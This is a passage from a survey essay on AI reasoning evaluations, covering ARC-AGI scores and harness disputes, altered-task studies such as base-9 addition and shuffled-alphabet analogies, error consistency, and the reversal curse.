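The colour of each row depends on the position of its grey cell, so the answer to the test is two red rows above a yellow one. The first example alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, but the second example rules that out because its top row turns yellow. People see such grids as pictures, while language models usually get them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

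### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Early systems did badly. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered a 2020 competition, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of small programs. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, partly by continuing to train a model on each puzzle's examples during the test.

OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, then scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). People averaged 64% on a different, somewhat easier set of tasks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

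ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the earlier test. Leading models scored a few percent at first, the winner of that year's competition scored 24%, and Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

This history counts against the slogan "Scale is all you need", at least if scale means more pretraining. Larger models improved steadily on other benchmarks while their ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on the test without step-by-step reasoning. But reasoning models start out as pretrained language models, so their success supports the modest version of the forerunner claim.

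The high scores may also be partly due to practice. The test tasks are secret, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the secret ones may no longer be unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is the standard ARC colour code, although the prompt didn't mention it.

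Beger and colleagues tested this by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". On the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The digits were arbitrary, so this is brittleness in the sense used earlier. However, the test was preliminary and covered only one model, which kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 performance.

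### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle using a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Beger and colleagues gave its 480 test items to three reasoning models from 2025 and asked them for both the rule and the output grid.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and took the one with the second-smallest number. This fit every example and gave the right answer, but it could have failed with a different numbering of the colours.

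With text input, o3 got 77% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73%. Researchers also classified the rules from runs in which o3 had programming tools, and found that about 27% of its correct answers relied on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people. The gap is probably real but hard to measure exactly, because about 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw the grids as pictures, without code numbers that could distract them.

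When the models got the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks but drew only 29% of the grids correctly. It often understood the puzzle but failed to read or draw the grid accurately.

A rule that someone has really grasped should be useful for more than one thing. In PotARCin, Beger and colleagues asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each ARC-AGI-1 rule in five ways:

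- write a program that carries it out;
- tell correct examples from incorrect ones;
- invent a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual format but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. More tellingly, models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly.

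On 50 new handmade puzzles, the same models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time, but there is no comparable human score. Two or three team members tried each puzzle, only in the usual format, and the team kept it if one of them solved it. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked consistency by giving models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

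If the model got either all ten grids or none right in each puzzle, both of those figures would be 63%. If it had the same 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result is between these two cases, which suggests that the model often uses a rule that works for some grids and not others. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but only 33% on counting puzzles.

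Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, which tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked different. The models therefore seem to form some abstractions, although nobody has yet altered these representations to test whether the models use them. The study covers only models with public weights, which are weaker than Astra, so it can't show how consistent the best systems of late 2026 are.

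### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After each action, the next picture appears. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. A new player has to try an action, see what changed and work out how to get around. Later the player faces guards, and then moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. The model first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

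The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the test. Early levels are easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The official results come from private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and share few of their mechanics.

### Scoring by the number of actions

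A program could win some games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, gives this formula for a completed level:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score.

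Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a model matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15

It has completed three of the five levels but scores only 15%, so a fair amount of success can still produce a low score. The score is also capped, so even a perfect run through the first three levels would earn only 6/15, or 40%.

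ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because people who gave up got nothing for the levels they missed, and half of those who finished a level needed at least as many actions as the median.

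### From 0.5% to 62.7%

| When | Model | Score on the private games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These scores all come from ARC Prize's own setup, which it now calls the Standard harness. The GPT-5.5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first published scores were slightly different, partly because the scoring was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players.

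Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup, the Provider Adapter harness. In a run with this harness at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient with their actions even after models learned to finish the games.

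Astra was efficient in other respects, but it cost more than human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while a human tester earned roughly $13 per attempt plus $5 for a win.

### Is remembering your own reasoning outside help?

The software around a model, called a harness, determines how much of the earlier play the model sees before each action. The Standard harness passes on the visible notes in the model's replies but discards its private reasoning. In July, OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

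OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, one to keep its private reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features.

OpenAI's best argument is that these are ordinary settings. It uses them in training and in its products, and they contain no information about the games. Human testers also remember why they made their last move, and this isn't considered outside help.

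ARC Prize had originally refused to use any special harness because the builders' knowledge of particular games could raise the score. This evidently happened with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%.

Chollet accepts that OpenAI's settings are different. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that companies are harder to compare when each uses its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both scores but still believes that a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

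The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers kept their memories, but the Standard harness is better for comparing it with earlier models. The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times as high.

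It is less clear why the second harness helps so much. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so the summaries or some other difference may account for much of the gain. On the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none, possibly because with reasoning off it did its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

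Neither harness gives a model lasting memory. Astra can use what it learns in a game for the rest of that game, but this isn't long-term memory storage, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

### How new were the games?

Counting actions measures how much experience a model needs within a game. Chollet's definition also includes the experience the model had before the game, and for a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows how much of that was relevant.

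A system can do well on grid puzzles through practice without being generally intelligent. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, with 18 million parameters, only on their grid puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77% with 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the far larger language models they tested, though those models had seen only three examples of each puzzle.

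Opus 5 may have had a similar advantage, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that its gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained it.

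OpenAI also released Astra after the format was public, so the same doubt applies. But Astra scored 99.9% on private games designed to differ from the public ones, which would have been hard to do by memorising particular games. More probably, Astra either learns unfamiliar games well in general or had a lot of practice with games of this broad type.

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people deal with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader worry that tests built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

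That worry applies to failures too. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation cited reasoning models' limited ability in new domains as a key argument that they fell short of AGI. In July, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% "scandalously bad", though he saw that the trend pointed to a near-perfect score by the end of the year. As with the Winograd schemas, anyone who cited the failures as evidence has to give the later success some weight too, though less because the models may have practiced for the tests.

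## Experiments that change familiar test questions

The ARC-AGI tests are an attempt to set tasks that no model has practised. An easier approach is to alter the questions in a test on which a model already does well. The new questions require the same ability but differ in a way that should not matter to anyone who has it, and the tester measures how far the score drops.

Almost every change makes some difference, so people need to take the altered test too. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of logic puzzles, then 70% after the tester replaces familiar names with invented words. That looks like brittleness. But if the same change takes people from 85% to 67%, the invented words made the puzzles harder for everyone. The useful number is the excess drop:

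excess drop = (model before − model after) − (people before − people after)

Here the difference is 20 − 18, or 2 points. If people's scores had fallen from 85% to 84%, it would be 19 points. Some of the best-known experiments left out this comparison.

### BERT without its word cues

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT 20 times on the test described earlier, in which it had to pick the statement that fits an argument. The best run scored 77% and the median run 71%. People scored 79.8% without training in the task and 90.9% with it. BERT had only 1,210 examples to learn from and was not given the background knowledge that the arguments require, so Niven and Kao doubted that it had learned to follow the arguments.

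In the first experiment, the researchers hid the arguments from BERT. In the voting-rights item that Mitchell and Krakauer reproduce, BERT would have to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony" without knowing what either statement was supposed to support. Nobody could do this by reasoning, yet BERT's best run still scored 71% on the test.

The statements themselves must therefore have contained clues. The strongest single clue was the word "not". In 64% of all the items it appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. Someone who always picked it, and guessed on the other items, would score:

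0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

On the test items alone, the same rule gives only about 52%. So "not", the example retellings of this experiment usually give, can't explain BERT's score by itself. BERT must have combined many weaker clues, and Niven and Kao found that it depended less on "not" than simpler networks did. They took this as a sign that BERT was a very strong learner, though it had learned the wrong thing.

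Next they added a reversed copy of every item. "Felons should be allowed to vote" becomes "Felons should not be allowed to vote", and the correct answer changes from the statement that car theft is a felony to the statement that it is not. Each pair of statements now appears twice, with a different correct answer each time, so a solver who ignores the argument gets exactly half right. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

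No people took the altered test, and some of the reversed arguments are awkward enough that people might have lost a few points. But BERT had scored nearly as well without the arguments as with them, which is strong evidence that it had no measurable ability to follow an argument.

That result concerns models from 2019, and Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, think later models are brittle in a milder way. They quote a 1981 description of hand-programmed systems as a plateau of competence with steep edges, and argue that unfamiliar input no longer breaks a system completely. But they still see later models' failures on altered tasks as evidence that the models rely on narrow tricks that don't transfer.

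### Adding in base 9

Much of their evidence on altered tasks comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. Each task changed a rule that normally holds. One was addition in base 9, where there is no digit 9 and you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. You write 3, carry 1, and get 43.

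A model might fail such a problem only because it hadn't understood the new rule. To check for this, they also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives some results for GPT-4, the strongest model, when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Items | Usual version | Altered version | Easy check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 1,000 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
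| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 113 | 73% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 81 | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 400 | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule changed | 100 | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 100 | 98% | 9% | 100% |

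Half of the chess openings were legal, so 54% is barely better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues had no human scores. They suggest that people could adapt given enough time, which is believable for the chess task but less obvious for base 9. Most people know by heart that 7 plus 5 is 12, but few learn the base 9 table at school, so an adult without pen and paper would probably make many mistakes. Some of GPT-4's 60-point drop must therefore reflect a harder task.

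Comparing the unfamiliar bases with each other avoids this problem. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Base 9 is not obviously harder than base 8, but bases 8 and 16 appear more often in the text that models learn from because computing uses them. Similarly, among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best at chords in the one that guitarists use most. These results are good evidence that its skill depended partly on how common a task was, and not only on how hard it was.

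GPT-4 also did much better when the prompt contained 16 worked additions. Its score rose from 39% to 88% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in base 9, but the improvement seems at least as important. A model that could only recite sums would not learn to add in a new base from 16 examples, so GPT-4 had most of a general method but often failed to apply it without examples. Wu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

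### The dispute over analogies

The best-controlled experiments concern analogies. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, without any examples in the prompt. It did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter puzzle. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

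A typical letter puzzle looks like this:

```
a b c d  ->  a b c e
i j k l  ->  ?
```

Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models the same kinds of puzzle with invented alphabets. For instance, if e and m swap places, the letter after l is e, so the answer becomes "i j k e". Other puzzles used symbols instead of letters. Every prompt included the alphabet.

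The 263 participants, recruited online, solved 14 puzzles each. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the invented ones. The contrast faded on harder puzzles because everyone did badly. When the solver had to make three further adjustments, such as reversing the order and ignoring distracting letters, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

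Lewis and Mitchell also altered number puzzles, in which the solver fills the blank in a 3×3 grid:

```
2  3  4
3  4  5
4  5  ?
```

In the original puzzles, the blank is always at the bottom right. The study moved it to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols, and tested 301 people on one version each.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
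| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original puzzles, but moving the blank lowered its score by 33 points and raised theirs by nearly 6, a relative drop of about 39 points. GPT-4 could still find the blank, locating it correctly in all nine trials. The original puzzles may have been easier for it because a blank in the last position turns the puzzle into a text to continue, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do. Replacing the digits hardly affected people or models, so the models weren't brittle to every change.

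There is less evidence from stories. In the original study, GPT-4 had to pick which of two stories was analogous to a third. It was right on 16 of 18 when the correct story came first and on 11 of 18 when it came second. A difference of five stories could be due to chance, but Lewis and Mitchell ran further tests and again found that the order affected GPT-4 but not people.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier version of the criticism about alphabets. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It used short programs to look up the letters' positions,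 without being told to, and then did about as well as people.

About 100 people took each of two versions of the test, one with steps of one letter and the other with steps of two. GPT-4 with programs solved 40 of 60 problems in the one-letter version and 30 of 60 in the two-letter version. In 46% of its errors, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell found in people. Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet, in case the first had leaked into the training data, and the scores barely changed.

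Their reply shows that GPT-4 could find the right rule for many of these puzzles, but it doesn't show that counting was the obstacle. The version with programs could also reason at length before answering, while the version without them had to give only its answer, so either the programs or the longer reasoning might account for the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet when asked directly, which is all the counting that the simplest puzzles need. The reply does not cover the number grids, where moving the blank requires no counting along an alphabet.

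Both sides have a point. Webb and colleagues assess whether a model can reason by analogy when nothing else interferes, while Lewis and Mitchell assess whether it does so reliably, as people do. Having the ability may be enough for partial generality, but a definition of AGI that includes reliability, like Marcus's, requires the model to use it reliably.

Later work on analogies hasn't settled the matter. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on an analogy task involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model fell short. The review warns that this was only one experimental setup. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found that Llama-3.1 70B got steadily worse at letter puzzles as they shuffled the alphabet further. They also looked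 inside the model for a concept of "next" shared by letter puzzles and ordinary lists. They didn't find the pattern they expected from a shared concept, but they acknowledge that differences between the tasks could be the reason.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

A program can easily alter school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers but keeping the structure, so that a model can't rely on having memorised the answers. The well-known GSM-Symbolic test does this, and some of its problems also contain an irrelevant clause. Its results are disputed, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) critically re-evaluates them.

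Chance alone can produce a small drop. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 original problems right and 92 of 100 altered ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 100) ≈ 0.035

With 100 original problems and 100 that use new numbers, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a 3-point drop in the score is almost no evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 problems of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the same drop would be fairly convincing. The new numbers also have to be about as easy to work with as the old ones. A child who can work out 6 × 7 without having memorised the answer may still get 68 × 79 wrong.

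The exact wording of a prompt adds more noise to test results, and this sensitivity is itself a form of brittleness. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2022 evaluation in which all 30 language models tested were sensitive to the prompt's formatting and examples.

Results on problems with irrelevant clauses are hard to interpret for another reason. For example, a problem might read, "A bakery sells 30 rolls in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. Ten of the afternoon rolls are slightly burnt. How many rolls does it sell?" The answer is 75, so a model that subtracts the burnt rolls and answers 65 is wrong. But pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and some of them would subtract the ten too. Without human scores on the same problems, we can't tell how much of a model's drop in score comes from weak reasoning and how much comes from a reasonable guess about how the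 question is meant to be read.

### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025 the debate had shifted to reasoning models. Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" questioned how well they reasoned. Critics objected that some of its puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, that others had no solution, and that the models could not use tools.

The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the first objection. In this puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, a model would need about 328,000 tokens to write out the solution for fifteen discs. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, it would run out before writing a third of the moves, even if its method was correct.

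*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a test of seven public reasoning models. One of them, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often ran past the output limit, even on moderately sized problems. Such answers count as wrong, but they aren't evidence of bad logic.

The same test also handles unsolvable items well. Each problem is a list of conditions, such as "A or B" and "not A or C", and the model has to decide whether they can all be true at once. Some lists are deliberately impossible, so the correct answer is "impossible". A model that answers "possible" must also give values for A, B and C that satisfy the list, because a model that tends to give that answer could otherwise look accurate without finding a solution. A test that includes impossible puzzles by mistake penalises a model for correctly answering that they have no solution.

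The objection about tools is weaker. A model that can write a few lines of code can print every move for a fifteen-disc tower, so a test that bans tools underestimates what the whole system can do. But the test is still a valid measure of what the model can do alone, just as a mental arithmetic test is still valid even though calculators exist. People would also lose their place somewhere in the 32,767 moves, so failure on a tower that tall is poor evidence of a difference between models and people.

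Any finding that depends on unsolvable puzzles or truncated answers should therefore be excluded. A drop in accuracy on solvable puzzles with short answers would avoid both objections. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) gives an example. The model has to plan a proof by choosing between several branches, only one of which leads to the conclusion, and the tester varies how far ahead it must look. Accuracy seems to stay above zero on long problems, but only because there are so few branches to choose from. Scores settle at roughly the rate expected from random guessing, which is half with two branches and a quarter with four. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest apparent accuracy on these problems, with answers averaging fewer than ten tokens. The researchers think it was mostly guessing.

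So the reasoning models of 2025 did have a limit that guessing could hide, but it was a limit on how much reasoning they could do, not brittleness as defined earlier. Problems that require looking further ahead are harder for people too.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lewis and Mitchell tested reasoning models, so their scores don't show how Astra would add in base 9 or complete a grid with the blank in the middle.

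Some of the weaknesses found in these experiments had already begun to shrink in GPT-4. Giving it worked examples removed most of the base 9 deficit, and letting it reason at length and run programs removed most of the trouble with shuffled alphabets. Reasoning models now reason at length by default, and the agents of 2026 also run programs, so they would very likely score far higher on the same tests.

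Sensitivity to arbitrary symbols has lasted longer. Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 kept roughly four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when other characters replaced the digits. This loss is much smaller than GPT-4's in base 9, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. GPT-4's score had barely changed when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in their grids with symbols, so a model can be robust to a change in one test but not in another.

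Models also still tend to treat a question that resembles a familiar kind as if it were that kind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which need an inventive reading, with questions that need a literal one. For example, "What has keys but can't open a door?" is a riddle whose answer is a piano, while "Who has keys and can open the door?" needs the name of a caretaker. In 573 trials, 100 people gave inventive readings 63% of the time on genuine riddles and 12% of the time on the literal questions. Overall, people gave literal readings more often than inventive ones, and models did the reverse.

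Only 66% of people's answers were correct, and more than half of their mistakes on genuine riddles came from taking the question too literally. But they changed their approach more than the models did when the question called for it. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern three years earlier, when GPT-4 kept applying the usual rules after the prompt had changed them.

The moved blank would be the most useful test to repeat, because it produced the largest excess drop and already has human scores. It would also be cheap, since Lewis and Mitchell offered their 301 participants $6 each, or about $1,800 in total.

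### How much ability is left

When a score falls on an altered test, the original score overstated the ability. It doesn't follow that the ability was absent. To see how much is left, it helps to allow for guessing:

share solved without guessing = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for random guessing, BERT's average score on the reversed arguments is (0.504 − 0.5) / 0.5, or less than 1%. GPT-4's corrected score on chess openings falls from 76% to 7% when the knights and bishops change places. In base 9, random guessing would almost never produce the right sum, so it explains almost none of GPT-4's 39% accuracy. The term "brittle" is therefore applied both to models that lose all their above-chance accuracy and to models that keep a good deal of it.

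These estimates are too low if the change made the task harder, and too high if the altered version was also in the training data, which Wu and colleagues admit they can't rule out. Lin recommends routinely checking whether an ability is stable under such changes, and describes current models as having real competence in limited areas without humanlike understanding. That description fits GPT-4's results better than saying that it reasons or that it recites.

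An unreliable ability is a serious problem for the claim that AGI has arrived, but it is compatible with partial generality. For the forerunner claim, the most relevant comparison is between successive models' scores on the altered tasks, because remembering the usual version better can't easily raise them. Wu and colleagues' data allow a small comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores on the altered tasks rose from 10% to 39% in base 9 addition, from 11% to 25% in predicting programs' output, from 42% to 83% in logic, from 7% to 61% in the card game and from 49% to 54% in chess.

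With the compass directions reversed, it fell from 29% to 9%. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models sometimes rely more heavily on what their training text usually says, and so do worse when a task contradicts it. This pattern was the exception in this small sample. If it were general, making models larger would make them more brittle.

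## How the models' errors differ from human errors

The experiments with altered questions measured how far a model's score fell. A score shows only how often a system is wrong, and two systems with the same score can miss different questions. This matters for the canary claim because inferring general ability from a sample of questions is less safe when the pattern of mistakes is unfamiliar.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

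Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two systems make mistakes on the same items, which they call error consistency. Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate systems agree on most items by chance, so the formula subtracts the agreement you would expect if their errors were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

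If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many of their 20 mistakes fall on the same questions:

| Mistakes in common | Questions on which they agree | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
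| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

In one experiment, people and image-recognition networks named the object in pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. κ averaged 0.33 between two people and about 0.07 between a person and a network, but it was 0.71 between two networks with quite different designs. With the accuracies in the table, two people would share about nine of their 20 mistakes, and a person and a network about five, compared with four by chance. More accurate networks were no closer to people on these pictures.

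A κ near zero is good evidence that two systems work differently, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work the same way. Two sorting programs, for example, can follow different procedures and always produce the same list.

We can't apply these figures to language models, because the networks only classified images. Research on language models more often compares which questions are hard for models and for people. This comparison is looser, because a model can do worst on the same questions as people and still get far more of them wrong.

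### Errors that follow the probability of the text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the way language models are trained to predict where they would make mistakes. Because the models learn to predict text, they should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One task was to decode a cipher by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two ciphers are equally complex, but the 13-place version is over 100 times more common online.

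GPT-4's accuracy on several tasks followed the same pattern:

| Task | Comparison | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a cipher | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |
| Encoding in a cipher | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |

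A phone's autocorrect makes similar mistakes because it prefers likely words, which helps it fix typing errors but also makes it spoil unusual names. People make such mistakes too when they proofread and see the word they expect. But someone with the alphabet written out could decode an improbable sentence one letter at a time, and would have little reason to replace it with a different sentence.

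Training by reward reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but sometimes used more tokens on the rare ones. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with "i", the model sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

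These results are from September 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is in late 2026. An agent that can run programs could avoid the effect on these tasks by writing a few lines of code to shift the letters. It would be harder to avoid on a task that no short program can do.

### Facts learned in one direction

If you learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, you can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model may not be able to. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when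 the question gave the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, it scored 50% in the same order and 0% in reverse.

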